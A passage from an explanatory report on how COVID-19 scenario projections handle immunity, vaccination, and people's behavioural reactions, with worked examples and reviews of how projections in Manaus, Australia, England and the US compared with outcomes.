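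Immunity may also have waned, or Gamma may have partly escaped it. Fading antibodies are only weak evidence of waning immunity, because other tests gave more stable results and people can remain protected after one type of antibody has declined. More contact could have contributed, but it can't explain the rise in R on its own, because R would have stayed below 1 even under normal contact if 76% had been immune to the virus in circulation. Several of these causes probably acted together, and we can't tell from the rise in R alone how much each contributed.

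Manaus is also evidence against a threshold of 10–20%. At least 44% of the population had been infected by July, yet cases rose slightly from mid-August, months before the Gamma wave peaked.

### Inferring infections from repeated antibody tests

Testing the same people repeatedly avoids part of the problem with fading antibodies. In *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025) linked samples from 6,734 blood donors between April 2020 and March 2021, including 2,747 who gave blood at least twice. They measured how much each repeat donor's antibody level had changed since the last donation. The changes fell into two groups, with a rise of about sixfold or more separating likely new infections from the rest. They also counted donors who went from negative to positive. A sharp rise can reveal a reinfection in someone who was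 already positive, which a single survey can't detect.

They estimated that each infection led to about 4.1 times as many suspected COVID-19 hospital admissions at the peak of the second wave as in the first. For the example city, a change of that size would lower the capacity ceiling from 1,600 infections a day to about 390. At an R of 1.5, infections would reach that lower ceiling in 17 days instead of 34. A band based on the first wave would then be wrong even if the estimates of R and immunity were right.

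Alexander and colleagues suggest that the increase may be due to Gamma's higher transmissibility or to people at high risk no longer taking precautions. Higher transmissibility alone seems insufficient, because it leads to more infections but not more admissions per infection. Better reporting of hospital cases probably explains little too, since the ratio of deaths to admissions was similar in both waves. However, the estimate of 4.1 may be too high. The calculation treats donors as no longer at risk after their first detected infection, so it undercounts infections if reinfections were common in the second wave. It may also miss infections if antibodies rose and faded between two donations, and nearly three quarters of the donors were men.

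### Waning and variants

Once people can be infected again, s must also account for the partial susceptibility of those who have been infected or vaccinated. Suppose 80% of a population has been infected or vaccinated, and this reduces their risk of infection by 75%. The effective susceptible fraction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. If waning or a new variant lowers protection to 50%, the fraction becomes 0.6. R rises by half, as it would if contact had risen by half, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. An antibody survey might show the same 80% before and after.

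In *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries*, Robert, Chapman and colleagues (2024) call the link between measures of immunity and the risk of infection "complex and unstable" for this reason. Their model for France, Czechia and Italy used vaccination, past cases and the dominant variant to forecast local cases. It counted a second vaccine dose only if people had received it in the past 120 days. Its median national forecasts were typically off by 25% for weekly cases over four weeks, but beyond two weeks its range of outcomes was too narrow. Robert and colleagues therefore added scenarios with higher and lower transmission, even though their model had detailed data on immunity.

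### Crossing immunity with controls in Australia

If advisers don't know the level of immunity, they can calculate R for different combinations of immunity and control. Australia did this in 2021 when planning how to reopen. It had kept infections very low, so immunity depended mainly on vaccinations, which the government could count. The main unknowns were how many people would get vaccinated and how well the vaccines would work.

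The Doherty Institute's *Doherty Modelling Report* (2021) gave the government tables based on "transmission potential", the R to expect if the virus spread widely in the general population. The institute, an infectious disease centre in Melbourne, started from a value of 3.6 for the Delta variant, with the minimal restrictions in New South Wales in March 2021 and contact tracing under strain. These are its results if adults of all ages have equal access to vaccines:

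| Vaccinated share of people aged 16 and over | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission potential, Delta | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transmission potential, vaccines half as effective | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Time under strict measures, partly effective tracing | 75% | 46% | 22% | 0% |
| Time under strict measures, optimal tracing | 35% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for Delta and assume light restrictions for the rest of the time. They come from a simple balance. If R is R1 under light restrictions and R2 under strict ones, infections neither grow nor shrink in the long run when the share of time under strict measures is

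ln(R1) / (ln(R1) − ln(R2))

With the values from the earlier New York illustration, 1.8 when open and 0.9 under restrictions, the formula gives 85%.

The table shows that vaccinating 80% of adults would not bring R below 1 by itself, but would make strict measures unnecessary if light ones continued. If vaccines were half as effective as assumed, R at 80% coverage would be 2.0 instead of 1.3, which would change the example city's reopening from medium to high risk. The result also depends on the starting value of R. Western Australia's was 4.5, which would raise the 1.3 to about 1.6.

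The institute also projected deaths over 180 days for a vaccination schedule closer to the actual programme. If the virus began to spread at 70% coverage, there would be 1,457 deaths with minimal restrictions and partly effective tracing, and 13 with light restrictions and optimal tracing. The two scenarios differ in both restrictions and tracing, so they don't show how many deaths better tracing alone would prevent.

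The Australia Institute, a think tank, objected in *A missed public feedback loop in the Doherty modelling?* (2021) that the modelling kept tracing equally effective throughout each scenario, when it would get worse as cases rose. The modellers knew this, and used two levels of tracing partly for that reason, but an outbreak could start at one level and end at the other. In *COVID-19 vaccine coverage targets to inform reopening plans* (Conway, Walker and colleagues, 2023), the modellers' later account of the work, optimal tracing cut transmission by 54% and partly effective tracing by 43%. Moving from the first to the second multiplies R by 1.24, so an R of 0.9 would become 1.1, and an outbreak that seemed to be under control could start growing simply because tracers had fallen behind.

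Delta was already spreading in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory before they reached 70% vaccination coverage. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* gives peaks of 1,495 cases a day in New South Wales and 1,955 in Victoria. Conway and colleagues calculated that starting with thousands of infections rather than tens at 70% coverage would produce a larger epidemic, because the virus would infect many people before they could be vaccinated. At 80% coverage, the starting number made little difference to the epidemic's size. State governments kept strict measures until 70% and relaxed them in steps at 70% and 80%. By November the Delta waves were declining and hospitals were coping, in line with the scenarios.

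Omicron arrived in late November 2021 and soon replaced Delta. The original model left out waning immunity and reinfection, which was reasonable for a few months of Delta in a population with little previous infection. Omicron escaped immunity more easily, was more transmissible and caused less severe illness, so the modellers had to revise their scenarios. The 2021 tables included a variant that halved the vaccines' effectiveness, but its transmissibility was the same as Delta's, so even the most pessimistic row did not account for Omicron's higher transmissibility.

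## When behaviour changes with the epidemic

People become more careful when they hear that infections or deaths are rising. They cancel visits, work from home and avoid crowded shops, so R falls even if the rules stay the same. When the news improves, they relax and R rises again. A fixed-R projection leaves out both reactions, so it tends to project too many infections when an epidemic is growing and too few when it is shrinking, which is when governments usually reopen.

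### A minimal model

The simplest way to include the reaction is to let infectious contact fall as infections rise:

R = Rn × s / (1 + I / H)

Rn is the value R would have under the current rules if nobody were cautious or immune, s is the susceptible fraction, and I is the number of new infections a day. H is the number of daily infections at which people halve their infectious contact, so a low H means a very cautious population.

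Suppose the city of one million reopens with 100 infections a day and an Rn of 1.5, and that H is 1,000. Multiplying infections by R every five days gives the last column of this table:

| Day | Fixed R of 1.5 | Constant contact, growing immunity | Contact falls as infections rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 760 | 750 | 320 |
| 50 | 5,800 | 4,900 | 450 |
| 75 | 43,800 | 14,500 | 460 |
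| 100 | 333,000 | 4,300 | 450 |

With constant contact, infections rise to a sharp peak of about 14,500 a day, and 59% of the city's residents have caught the virus by day 100. With the cautious reaction, infections level off at around 450 a day, and only 4% have caught it by then. Caution holds R near 1, so the plateau lasts as long as most people remain susceptible. Daily infections would take more than a year to halve in this model.

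Setting R to 1 and s to roughly 1 gives the height of the plateau:

I = H × (Rn − 1)

For the city, the plateau is 500. The simulated values are slightly lower because some people become immune. If a further reopening step raises Rn by 20% to 1.8, the plateau rises to 800. An analyst using a contact multiplier would see an R of 1 on the plateau, raise it to 1.2 and project infections doubling every 19 days. The step does harm in both calculations, but the hospitals fill only in the second. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on H, which nobody knows in advance. With an Rn of 1.5, the plateau stays below the ceiling of 1,600 only if H is below 3,200.

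The same formula shows why a low R can be misleading when infections are falling. Suppose a city has 1,000 infections a day and restrictions that give an Rn of 1.2. Caution halves contact, so the observed R is 0.6, and infectious contact could apparently rise by 67% before infections start to grow. If R stayed at 0.6, the city would have 6 infections a day after 50 days. In the model, people relax as infections fall, and the city still has about 230 a day (ignoring new immunity). By then R has risen to 0.98 under the same restrictions, so there is almost no room to reopen.

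People also react late, especially if they respond to deaths. If the city's residents respond to infections from 20 days earlier, daily infections climb to about 990 around day 50, fall to 170 around day 90 and rise again to 650 about eight weeks later. R moves between about 1.4 and 0.7 even though the rules don't change.

### Evidence from the first wave

If people and governments everywhere react to the epidemic, R should move towards 1 in places with very different policies. In *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024) estimated the growth rate of daily deaths in many locations and found roughly this pattern. The growth rate fell rapidly from high levels in the first 30 days and then fluctuated around zero, which corresponds to an R around 1.

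A 2020 version of the paper described R as staying near 1 almost everywhere after the first month. The published version qualifies this, reporting that growth rates fluctuated substantially and that differences between locations stayed large. In a separate conference paper, Atkeson and colleagues showed that a simple model with a behavioural reaction reproduced the early fall in growth rates but missed many other features of the data. The pattern could also arise from governments tightening rules when hospitals fill up, so it can't show how much people would limit their contacts once the rules are gone.

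Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) studied the shape of epidemics in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*. Their model resembles the one above, but people react to daily deaths, and an exponent k sets how abruptly they do so:

R = R0 × s / (1 + (d / dc)^k)

Here d is the number of deaths a day and dc is the number at which transmission halves. Deaths plateau at dc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k) a day. For a population of ten million with an R0 of 3 and a dc of 50, the plateau is 100 deaths a day if k is 1, 71 if k is 2 and 59 if k is 4. If 1% of infected people die, 100 deaths a day correspond to 10,000 infections a day. Longer delays between infection and death produced larger oscillations, as in the example city.

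They compared the model with deaths in the 17 US states whose smoothed daily deaths had peaked above 10 by 7 June 2020. Deaths generally fell much more slowly than they had risen. Minnesota and North Carolina came closest to a plateau, while Indiana and Maryland had more distinct peaks. Early IHME forecasts assumed a symmetric curve, so they projected a decline as fast as the rise.

The phone data fitted less well. If people simply responded to deaths, they would have moved around least when deaths were highest, but in all of the states except New York and Washington, movement began to recover before deaths peaked. Weitz and colleagues could reproduce the early recovery by adding fatigue, which made people go out more as total deaths accumulated. In this model, deaths peaked once and declined if people also made each contact safer, for example by wearing masks. Otherwise, infections continued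 until immunity stopped them. A governor in June could not have known from movement data alone which of these to expect.

### Voluntary caution and official orders

Whether reopening changes behaviour depends on how much of the earlier caution was voluntary. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone records of customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March and mid-May 2020 to compare similar businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for instance, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, did not.

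Customer visits fell by 60%, and government orders explained only about 7 percentage points of this. Simply comparing places and weeks with and without an order would have made the orders seem responsible for most of the fall, because governments imposed them just as people were becoming afraid. Visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. Imposing an order reduced visits by 8%, and repealing one raised them by 5%.

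If infectious contact were proportional to visits, repealing an order would raise an R of 0.8 to only 0.84. But visits fell to about 40% of normal at their lowest, so a full return would multiply them by 2.5. The return of confidence could therefore raise R far more than the repeal, and it need not happen on the same day.

There are reasons not to apply the 5% directly. Counts of visits to businesses exclude schools, most offices and private homes. Places without a stay-at-home order often had other restrictions, and an order in one town may have alarmed people in the next. Italy's regional tiers also suggest a larger role for rules, since visits to shops and leisure venues fell much further in red areas than in yellow ones. Red areas also had more severe epidemics, so fear probably explains part of that gap. The voluntary share of caution probably differs between countries and waves.

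### Bias from ignoring the reaction

In a standard model with constant contact, early growth determines R0, which determines the share of people who eventually catch the virus. That share is 58% for an R0 of 1.5 and 94% for an R0 of 3. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, showed that this link weakens once people change their behaviour. Two epidemics can start equally fast and end with very different totals, depending partly on whether people respond only to current infections or also to past ones. They therefore advise against predicting the total from early growth.

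In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) measured the bias from ignoring behaviour change by fitting four models to the first wave in 19 US states and the District of Columbia. One model assumed constant contact, and in the other three behaviour responded to deaths. The constant-contact model gave a lower R0 in all 20 places, with a median difference of 1.26. It also gave a larger final epidemic in all 20, by a median of 3 percentage points. A single transmission rate has to fit both the fast rise and the slow decline, so it ends up too low for the beginning and too high for the rest. When they generated artificial data from a model with a known R0 and a known reaction to deaths, the constant-contact model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size of the epidemic.

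Using R0 from such a model for "back to normal" would make a full reopening look safer than it is. The models with a reaction fitted deaths better in at least 18 of the 20 places, but the simple model did better in New York and Iowa. The better fit is not surprising, since the first wave included lockdowns and the simple model had no mechanism for reducing contact. Pant and colleagues excluded places where deaths stayed high after the peak, so the 20 are not typical of the whole country.

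Estimates of R0 can still depend on the choice of model when behaviour is included. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) fitted three behavioural models to the first wave in nine places. The R0 estimates for London were fairly close, between 2.4 and 2.8. For Santiago de Chile, the model based on phone data gave 4.2, while the other two gave 1.9 and 1.8.

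People's reaction to changing risk is hardest to estimate when a government is planning its first reopening. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, tested this on simulated epidemics. Even with accurate disease data and a correctly structured model, their estimates of the behavioural parameters were biased when the data covered only the first wave. The delay between a change in risk and society's response was about as long as a wave, so one wave contained too little evidence of how people behave afterwards.

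### Do behavioural models forecast better?

Gozzi and colleagues also used their three models to forecast weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. In the first model, susceptible people join a cautious group as reported deaths rise and later leave it. The second reduces transmission directly according to recent and total deaths. The third takes contact levels from Google's phone data and holds them at their last observed value during the forecast, so it is close to a fixed-R projection.

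They compared each model with a baseline that simply repeats the last weekly number of deaths. The score penalizes both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, and a ratio below 1 means that the model beat the baseline:

| Model | Median score relative to baseline | Forecasts better than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Phone data, contact held constant | 0.67 | 60% |
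| Direct reduction in transmission | 0.83 | 58% |

The model with a cautious group did best overall, but the model that held contact constant did nearly as well and had the best median score in six of the nine places. But it did significantly worse than the baseline in Bogotá, where movement had fallen early in response to the global emergency, before the local epidemic grew. The model with a direct reduction in transmission did worse than the baseline in Rio de Janeiro. Combining all three models usually worked better than using any single one.

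A four-week forecast of deaths is a lenient test of the assumption that contact stays constant, because deaths lag infections by weeks. The forecasts also used corrected data that nobody had at the time. Behavioural reactions should matter more over longer periods, and some evidence supports this. According to UConn Today's *Human Behavior is Key to Building a Better Long-term COVID Forecast*, Hazhir Rahmandad and Ran Xu examined the models submitted to the CDC and recommend simple transmission models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) found that a model without behavioural changes fitted New York City's first wave reasonably well but failed to capture the second.

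The most recent test covers 60 and 90 days. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, estimated how people weigh the risk of infection against the cost of keeping their distance. They trained the model on 120 days of data from 2020 and compared its forecasts with those of a seasonal model without behaviour:

| State | Change in error, 60 days | Change in error, 90 days |
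|---|---|---|
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In Colorado, the assumed seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce the next wave, so adding behaviour to the model helped little. In California, the behavioural model missed the timing and size of the winter peak. The estimated reaction was also unstable in Texas, where the model implied growing waves when trained on 90 days of data and shrinking waves when trained on 120 or 150.

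The comparison model assumed that nobody kept their distance, although many people were doing so. This makes it much easier to beat than a projection from the last observed R, which already reflects how cautious people were at the time. The results therefore show that ignoring behaviour altogether makes projections worse, but not how much Hong and colleagues would have improved on a fixed-R projection.

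### Warnings that change the outcome

A published projection can change behaviour. Alessandro Vespignani, one of the researchers behind the nine-place comparison, told Northeastern University (2025) that this makes epidemic forecasting different from weather forecasting. Opening umbrellas doesn't stop the rain, but if everyone becomes more careful, the epidemic takes a different course, so a warning can prove wrong because people believed it. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that a milder outlook can have the opposite effect, by encouraging an easing of measures that raises the peak again.

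Suppose people in the example city respond to the published forecast for day 25 instead of to current infections, and a forecast of 5,000 infections a day would make them halve their contact. With an Rn of 1.5, the fixed-R forecast is 759. Publishing it makes people reduce contact enough to lower the actual number to 375. Publishing 375 instead would make them reduce contact less, and the actual number would be 529. Only a forecast of 480 would come true. To find it, the forecaster would have to know exactly how the public reacts, and publishing it would prevent fewer infections than publishing 759.

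A warning can fail for reasons other than people acting on it. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) argues that a decline in traditional burials, which spread the virus, may have kept the West African epidemic from reaching the more pessimistic early projections. The model came within 8% of the reported final size, but only once it included data from November 2014 onwards. More burial teams were also working by then, so the decline doesn't reflect voluntary change alone. People who did change their practices may have been responding to the deaths around them rather than to the projections.

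A scenario avoids part of the problem because a statement like "If contact stays at this level, hospitals will be full in July" doesn't become false when people reduce their contact. But readers may remember only "hospitals will be full in July", so the condition belongs in the headline as well as the methods.

### Projecting when people may react

Advisers can limit the error by projecting over shorter periods. In the example city, some people are already cautious at 100 infections a day, so an analyst would measure an R of 1.36, not 1.5. If the analyst holds R at 1.36, the projection is 3% too high after ten days, 45% too high after 25 and nearly five times too high after 50. Changing behaviour probably contributed to the large errors that Bhatia and colleagues found near turning points.

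Short projections need frequent updates. *Adaptive Epidemic Forecasting and Community Risk Evaluation of COVID-19* (Gopalakrishnan, Navalekar and colleagues, 2021) describes an IBM system that reran its projections every three days. The system searched the case data for turning points and let the transmission rate change there. It accepted a turning point only after checking the direction of cases over the following two weeks, and it used phone data to anticipate changes that cases did not yet show.

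For longer periods, a scenario can include the government's reaction, as the New York scenario with triggers did. The trigger has to allow for delay. If R is 1.5 and it takes three weeks to detect the growth and reduce transmission, the city must act at about 290 infections a day to stay below 1,600. With a delay of two weeks, it could wait until about 510 a day.

The public's reaction is harder to specify, so a range is more honest than a single estimate. For an Rn of 1.5, allowing for immunity, the minimal model gives:

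| Reaction | Contact halves at | Days until 1,600 infections a day | Highest daily infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 35 | 14,500 |
| Weak | 5,000 a day | 49 | 1,900 |
| Strong | 1,000 a day | Never | 460 |
| Strong, 20 days late | 1,000 a day | Never | 990 |

Even the weak reaction removes most of the peak, but it delays when hospitals reach their ceiling by only two weeks. Under the 42-day rule from the earlier example, that delay would move the plan from high to medium risk, although hospitals would still run out of beds. Advisers who include a reaction should therefore report peak infections as well as the time to the ceiling.

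There is still a good case for publishing the projection that leaves out people's reactions to the epidemic, because it needs fewer assumptions and shows what their caution would have to prevent. A plan that is safe only because people will become frightened also brings harms that the infection curve doesn't show, including empty businesses and a long plateau of illness and death. If the only published scenario assumes strong caution, its reassuring result may persuade people that they needn't be cautious.

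However, the projection must then match its description. Holding the last observed R constant shows what happens if people remain as careful as they are now. To show what happens if nobody is cautious, analysts have to remove the effect of current caution from R, which in the example means using 1.5 instead of 1.36. When infections are falling, they should add a scenario in which R rises as people relax, because today's R may be the lowest possible under the current rules.

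## Checking and reporting scenario bands

A scenario is harder to check against outcomes than a forecast. If a forecaster expects hospitals to admit 40 to 70 patients a day in mid-June and they admit 90, the forecast was wrong. Suppose a scenario gave the same range but assumed a 20% rise in infectious contact. The model was poor if contact rose by exactly 20%, but it could still be sound if contact rose by 50%. Even a close match between projected and actual admissions doesn't show that the model was sound, because a wrong assumption and a wrong model can cancel each other out.

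### Finding the source of a miss

Suppose the city of one million has 100 infections a day and a last observed R of 0.9. Before shops open, analysts project three scenarios with a generation interval of five days:

| Assumed rise in contact | R | Infections on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 95 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 154 |
| 40% | 1.26 | 365 |

Four weeks later the city has 280 infections a day. A contact survey shows that contact rose by 25%, so the analysts should score the scenario that assumed a 20% rise, which was 126 infections a day too low. The 40% scenario came closest to 280, but that doesn't show that contact rose by about 40% or that the model works.

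To see how much of the error came from the assumption about contact, the analysts rerun the model with a 25% rise in contact and change nothing else. R becomes 1.125 and the model projects 193 infections. The wrong assumption therefore accounts for 39 of the 126 infections that the original projection missed. The other 87 come from the model or its starting values, and a small error in R would be enough to explain them. If R was really 0.96 before the reopening, a 25% rise gives an R of 1.2 and 278 infections.

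This works only if the analysts wrote down their assumptions beforehand, along with the data they would use to check each one. Otherwise they can choose the scenario that fits the outcome, as Yu and colleagues did in Texas, and learn little about the assumptions or the model.

England's reopening in 2021 shows how errors can cancel. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) reviewed six sets of projections their University of Warwick group had made for the government. In the first set, from February 2021, the two scenarios closest to people's actual behaviour assumed they would stay fairly cautious after the last restrictions ended. Hospital admissions in the second half of the year lay well within the wide 95% intervals, although the model projected too many deaths.

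Several of the assumptions behind this good result were wrong. The model left out the Delta variant, which raised R by an estimated 67%, and assumed faster vaccination than actually occurred. Both errors lowered the projections. The model also underestimated how well vaccines worked and how cautious people would remain, which raised the projections. Without a rerun, nobody can tell how the model would have done with the right assumptions.

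Keeling and colleagues inferred people's caution from the epidemic itself, so a flaw in the model could look like a change in behaviour. Their estimates matched Google's movement data well for workplaces and stations in London, but less well in North West England. An independent measure such as movement data is a safer basis than inferred caution for choosing which scenario to score.

### The Academy of Medical Sciences' winter scenarios

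To help the UK government prepare for winter, the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Preparing for a challenging winter 2020/21* (July 2020) considered what would happen if R rose in September to a fixed value of 1.1, 1.5 or 1.7. In its "reasonable worst-case scenario", with an R of 1.7, it projected 119,900 deaths in UK hospitals by the end of June 2021 (95% interval 24,500 to 251,000). For the lower values it published curves but no totals.

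The projected epidemic peaks in the middle of winter, which could not happen if R stayed at 1.7. The 1.7 therefore seems to describe R before additional immunity slows the epidemic in the model. The scenario also assumed that the country could not impose another lockdown as effective as the one in March 2020. The Academy expected the government to intervene if R rose sharply, so it did not think this assumption would necessarily hold.

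The winter turned out as follows:

| | Scenario with an R of 1.7 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| R in early autumn | 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Restrictions | No lockdown as effective as in March | Lockdowns in England in November and January |
| Peak in deaths | January or February, similar to spring | Second half of January, slightly above spring |
| Deaths, September to June | 119,900 in UK hospitals | Over 87,000 in England and Wales, in all places |

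The autumn values of R come from SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020). The death figures come from a provisional count in an expert comment published by the UK's Science Media Centre, in which the winter peak is over 9,000 deaths a week, compared with 8,348 in spring.

The two death totals cover different places. If people in Scotland and Northern Ireland died at the same rate as those in England and Wales, the UK total would be about 98,000. Hospital deaths must have been fewer than that, so the Academy's central figure was too high. Its interval contains the outcome, but the upper end is ten times the lower, so falling within it is a weak test of the projection.

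The timing and height of the peak match the scenario well, but the causes probably differ. In the model, infections stop growing because fewer people remain susceptible. Actual deaths peaked two to three weeks after England's January lockdown began, about the usual delay from infection to death, so the restrictions are more likely than immunity to explain the turning point.

Judged by its starting R, the scenario with an R of 1.5 was closer to reality than the worst case. It is the one that analysts should score, and the Academy gave no death total for it. Even with a total, they would have to adjust for events that none of the scenarios included:

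- The Alpha variant increased deaths. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* describes it as the cause of the severe second wave that led to the lockdown of 5 January.
- The lockdowns reduced deaths, in November as well as in January.
- Vaccination began in December and can have had little effect on a peak in January. It probably sped up the decline in spring.
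- Better treatment also saved lives. The Academy noted that its projections did not take into account dexamethasone, a drug that had just been shown to reduce mortality.

These directions are fairly clear, but the sizes of the effects are not. To estimate them, analysts would have to rerun the Academy's model with the observed R, then add the lockdowns, Alpha and vaccination one at a time. The estimates would depend on the order in which these were added, because a lockdown prevents more deaths when a more transmissible variant is spreading.

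A worst case can also be useful without coming true, if it leads people to prepare. Stephen Holgate, who led the work, told reporters "This is not a prediction, but it is a possibility", according to SABC News' *Worst case UK winter could see 120 000 COVID deaths*. Pagel writes in *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare* that the government received the report through SAGE, its scientific advisory group. Whether the report helped hospitals and contact tracers prepare is a separate question from whether its figure of 119,900 deaths was accurate.

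### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) is the largest evaluation of epidemic scenarios so far. The hub has combined the work of many American modelling teams since December 2020, and the paper examined the 14 rounds of projections it released between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant.

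Howerton and colleagues first checked the assumptions. For each factor, the hub usually tried to choose a low and a high value that the true value would fall between. Of the 28 factors, 19 could be compared with data, and the hub succeeded for 14 of them. But variants that the scenarios had not anticipated made seven of the 14 rounds of projections out of date, after an average of 22 weeks. The hub also took an average of five weeks to publish projections after settling the scenarios, so some of their useful period had passed by then.

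To select the projections to score, they next dropped every week after an unanticipated variant reached half of national infections, then kept the one or two scenarios closest to the actual vaccination and variant data. This left 31% of all scenario-weeks (one week of one scenario). Choosing one scenario out of four would leave only 25% even if no surprise ever occurred, so the 31% is not a success rate.

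For the remaining weeks, they compared the hub's combined projection with two simple alternatives. One assumed that numbers would stay at their current level. The other used forecasts made only four weeks ahead. An error ratio below 1 means that the hub did better:

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations within the hub's 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same, median of individual models | 40% | 42% | 42% |
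| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Individual models were far too confident, and combining them removed much, but not all, of that overconfidence. The hub clearly did better than an assumption of no change. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, but these used more recent data for most of the period and are not available months in advance. The comparison also favours the hub in one way, because the scenarios closest to what happened were selected afterwards, while forecasters get only one attempt.

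The hub was poor at predicting growth. It classified the trend correctly as rising, flat or falling in 43% of weeks, compared with 33% for random guesses. When numbers were rising, it predicted the rise only 24% of the time, although this is the warning a government most needs when it is about to reopen.

Projections could be poor even when the assumptions behind them were good. The two rounds before the Delta wave used the right range for Delta's transmissibility, yet their projections had the worst scores of any period. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection waned faster than expected and that people became less careful after a quiet early summer. The hub's projections were best in the first Omicron wave, when early data from South Africa were available and behaviour was fairly stable. Howerton and colleagues also found that the scenarios whose assumptions were closest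 to what happened had the best scores in only 57% of comparisons, so scenarios with less accurate assumptions sometimes scored better.

For reopening decisions, the main gap is that Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check assumptions about the level of restrictions, which varied between scenarios in three early rounds. The scenarios they selected were therefore the closest to actual vaccination and variants, but may have been far off in behaviour. They suggest rerunning the models with observed data as a better test of the models themselves.

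The hub's later scenarios covered longer periods. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes a round from June 2023 with six scenarios and two years of projections. The second year was probably more useful for comparing booster policies than for predicting admissions, because new variants had quickly made earlier rounds out of date.

Recent work has focused on making such projects easier to run. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, from October 2025, describes shared software and data standards for collecting, combining and evaluating projections. These could save weeks at the start of an outbreak, and a common format makes it easier to go back and score old projections, but they don't supply the missing data on behaviour. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance for American health departments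 from the same month, begins by separating forecasts from scenarios, which suggests that the distinction still needs explaining.

### Seventeen models of one county

An earlier project tested how far models agree when they all receive the same reopening question. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams to compare four strategies for an imaginary US county of 100,000 people. By 15 May 2020 the county had recorded 180 cases and six deaths. Schools would stay closed, and the strategies differed only in when non-essential workplaces reopened. The combined results for the next six months were:

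| Strategy | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | About 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | About 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen immediately | 48,100 | 0 |

Shea and colleagues had hoped that the 5% rule would allow an earlier reopening with little harm to health, but it nearly doubled infections compared with staying closed. The combined projections also showed differences in risk between policies with similar median peaks. With 200 hospital beds, the county had an 11% chance of running out if workplaces stayed closed and a 34% chance if they reopened two weeks after the peak.

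The 17 models mostly ranked the strategies in the same order, but their estimates of the number of infections varied widely. A risk band label such as "high" depends on that number. The models are good evidence that one plan is riskier than another, but much weaker evidence that a plan will keep the county below its hospital capacity.

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. In the first round, teams counted the days of closure from different starting dates, so they gave different answers even for the strategy of never reopening. Several models never reached the original reopening trigger of 1% of the peak. After a discussion, Shea and colleagues defined the terms, raised the trigger to 5% and asked for new projections. The first results were ready after one month, but the whole process took about two, which is too slow for many reopening decisions.

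A later comparison used 84 real counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until mid-November. The median county reported 48 deaths, and the middle half reported between 27 and 71. The models had projected a median of 73, with the middle half between 12 and 228. The projection was reasonable, but the comparison tests only the strategy of staying closed. The ranking of the four strategies still depends on agreement between the models, which could all be wrong in the same way.

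### How ministers read the scenarios

A well-made scenario can still mislead people who mistake it for a forecast. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the public inquiry into the UK's handling of COVID-19, Hallett (2025) found that this happened often and that ministers "failed to grasp" the difference.

Between 9 and 19 October 2020, modellers in SPI-M-O worked out what could happen in England if nobody took further action and transmission rose by about 10% over the winter. In their scenarios, deaths peaked in December at around 2,000 a day. SPI-M-O set out the assumptions on 31 October. By then, England had introduced local tiers of restrictions, which the scenarios left out. SPI-M-O stressed that the curves were not precise predictions, but the government used them in its public case for a second lockdown.

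The lockdown then removed the condition the curves depended on, much as Italy's restrictions removed the condition behind its high risk ratings. When deaths stayed below the curves, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction. A fair check would have compared deaths with the models' results once they included the tiers and the lockdown.

Hallett also describes difficulties with more basic ideas. In July 2020 the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, noted that Prime Minister Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". A range of R values is unlikely to help a leader who has this difficulty, which is another reason to define bands by the time until hospitals fill.

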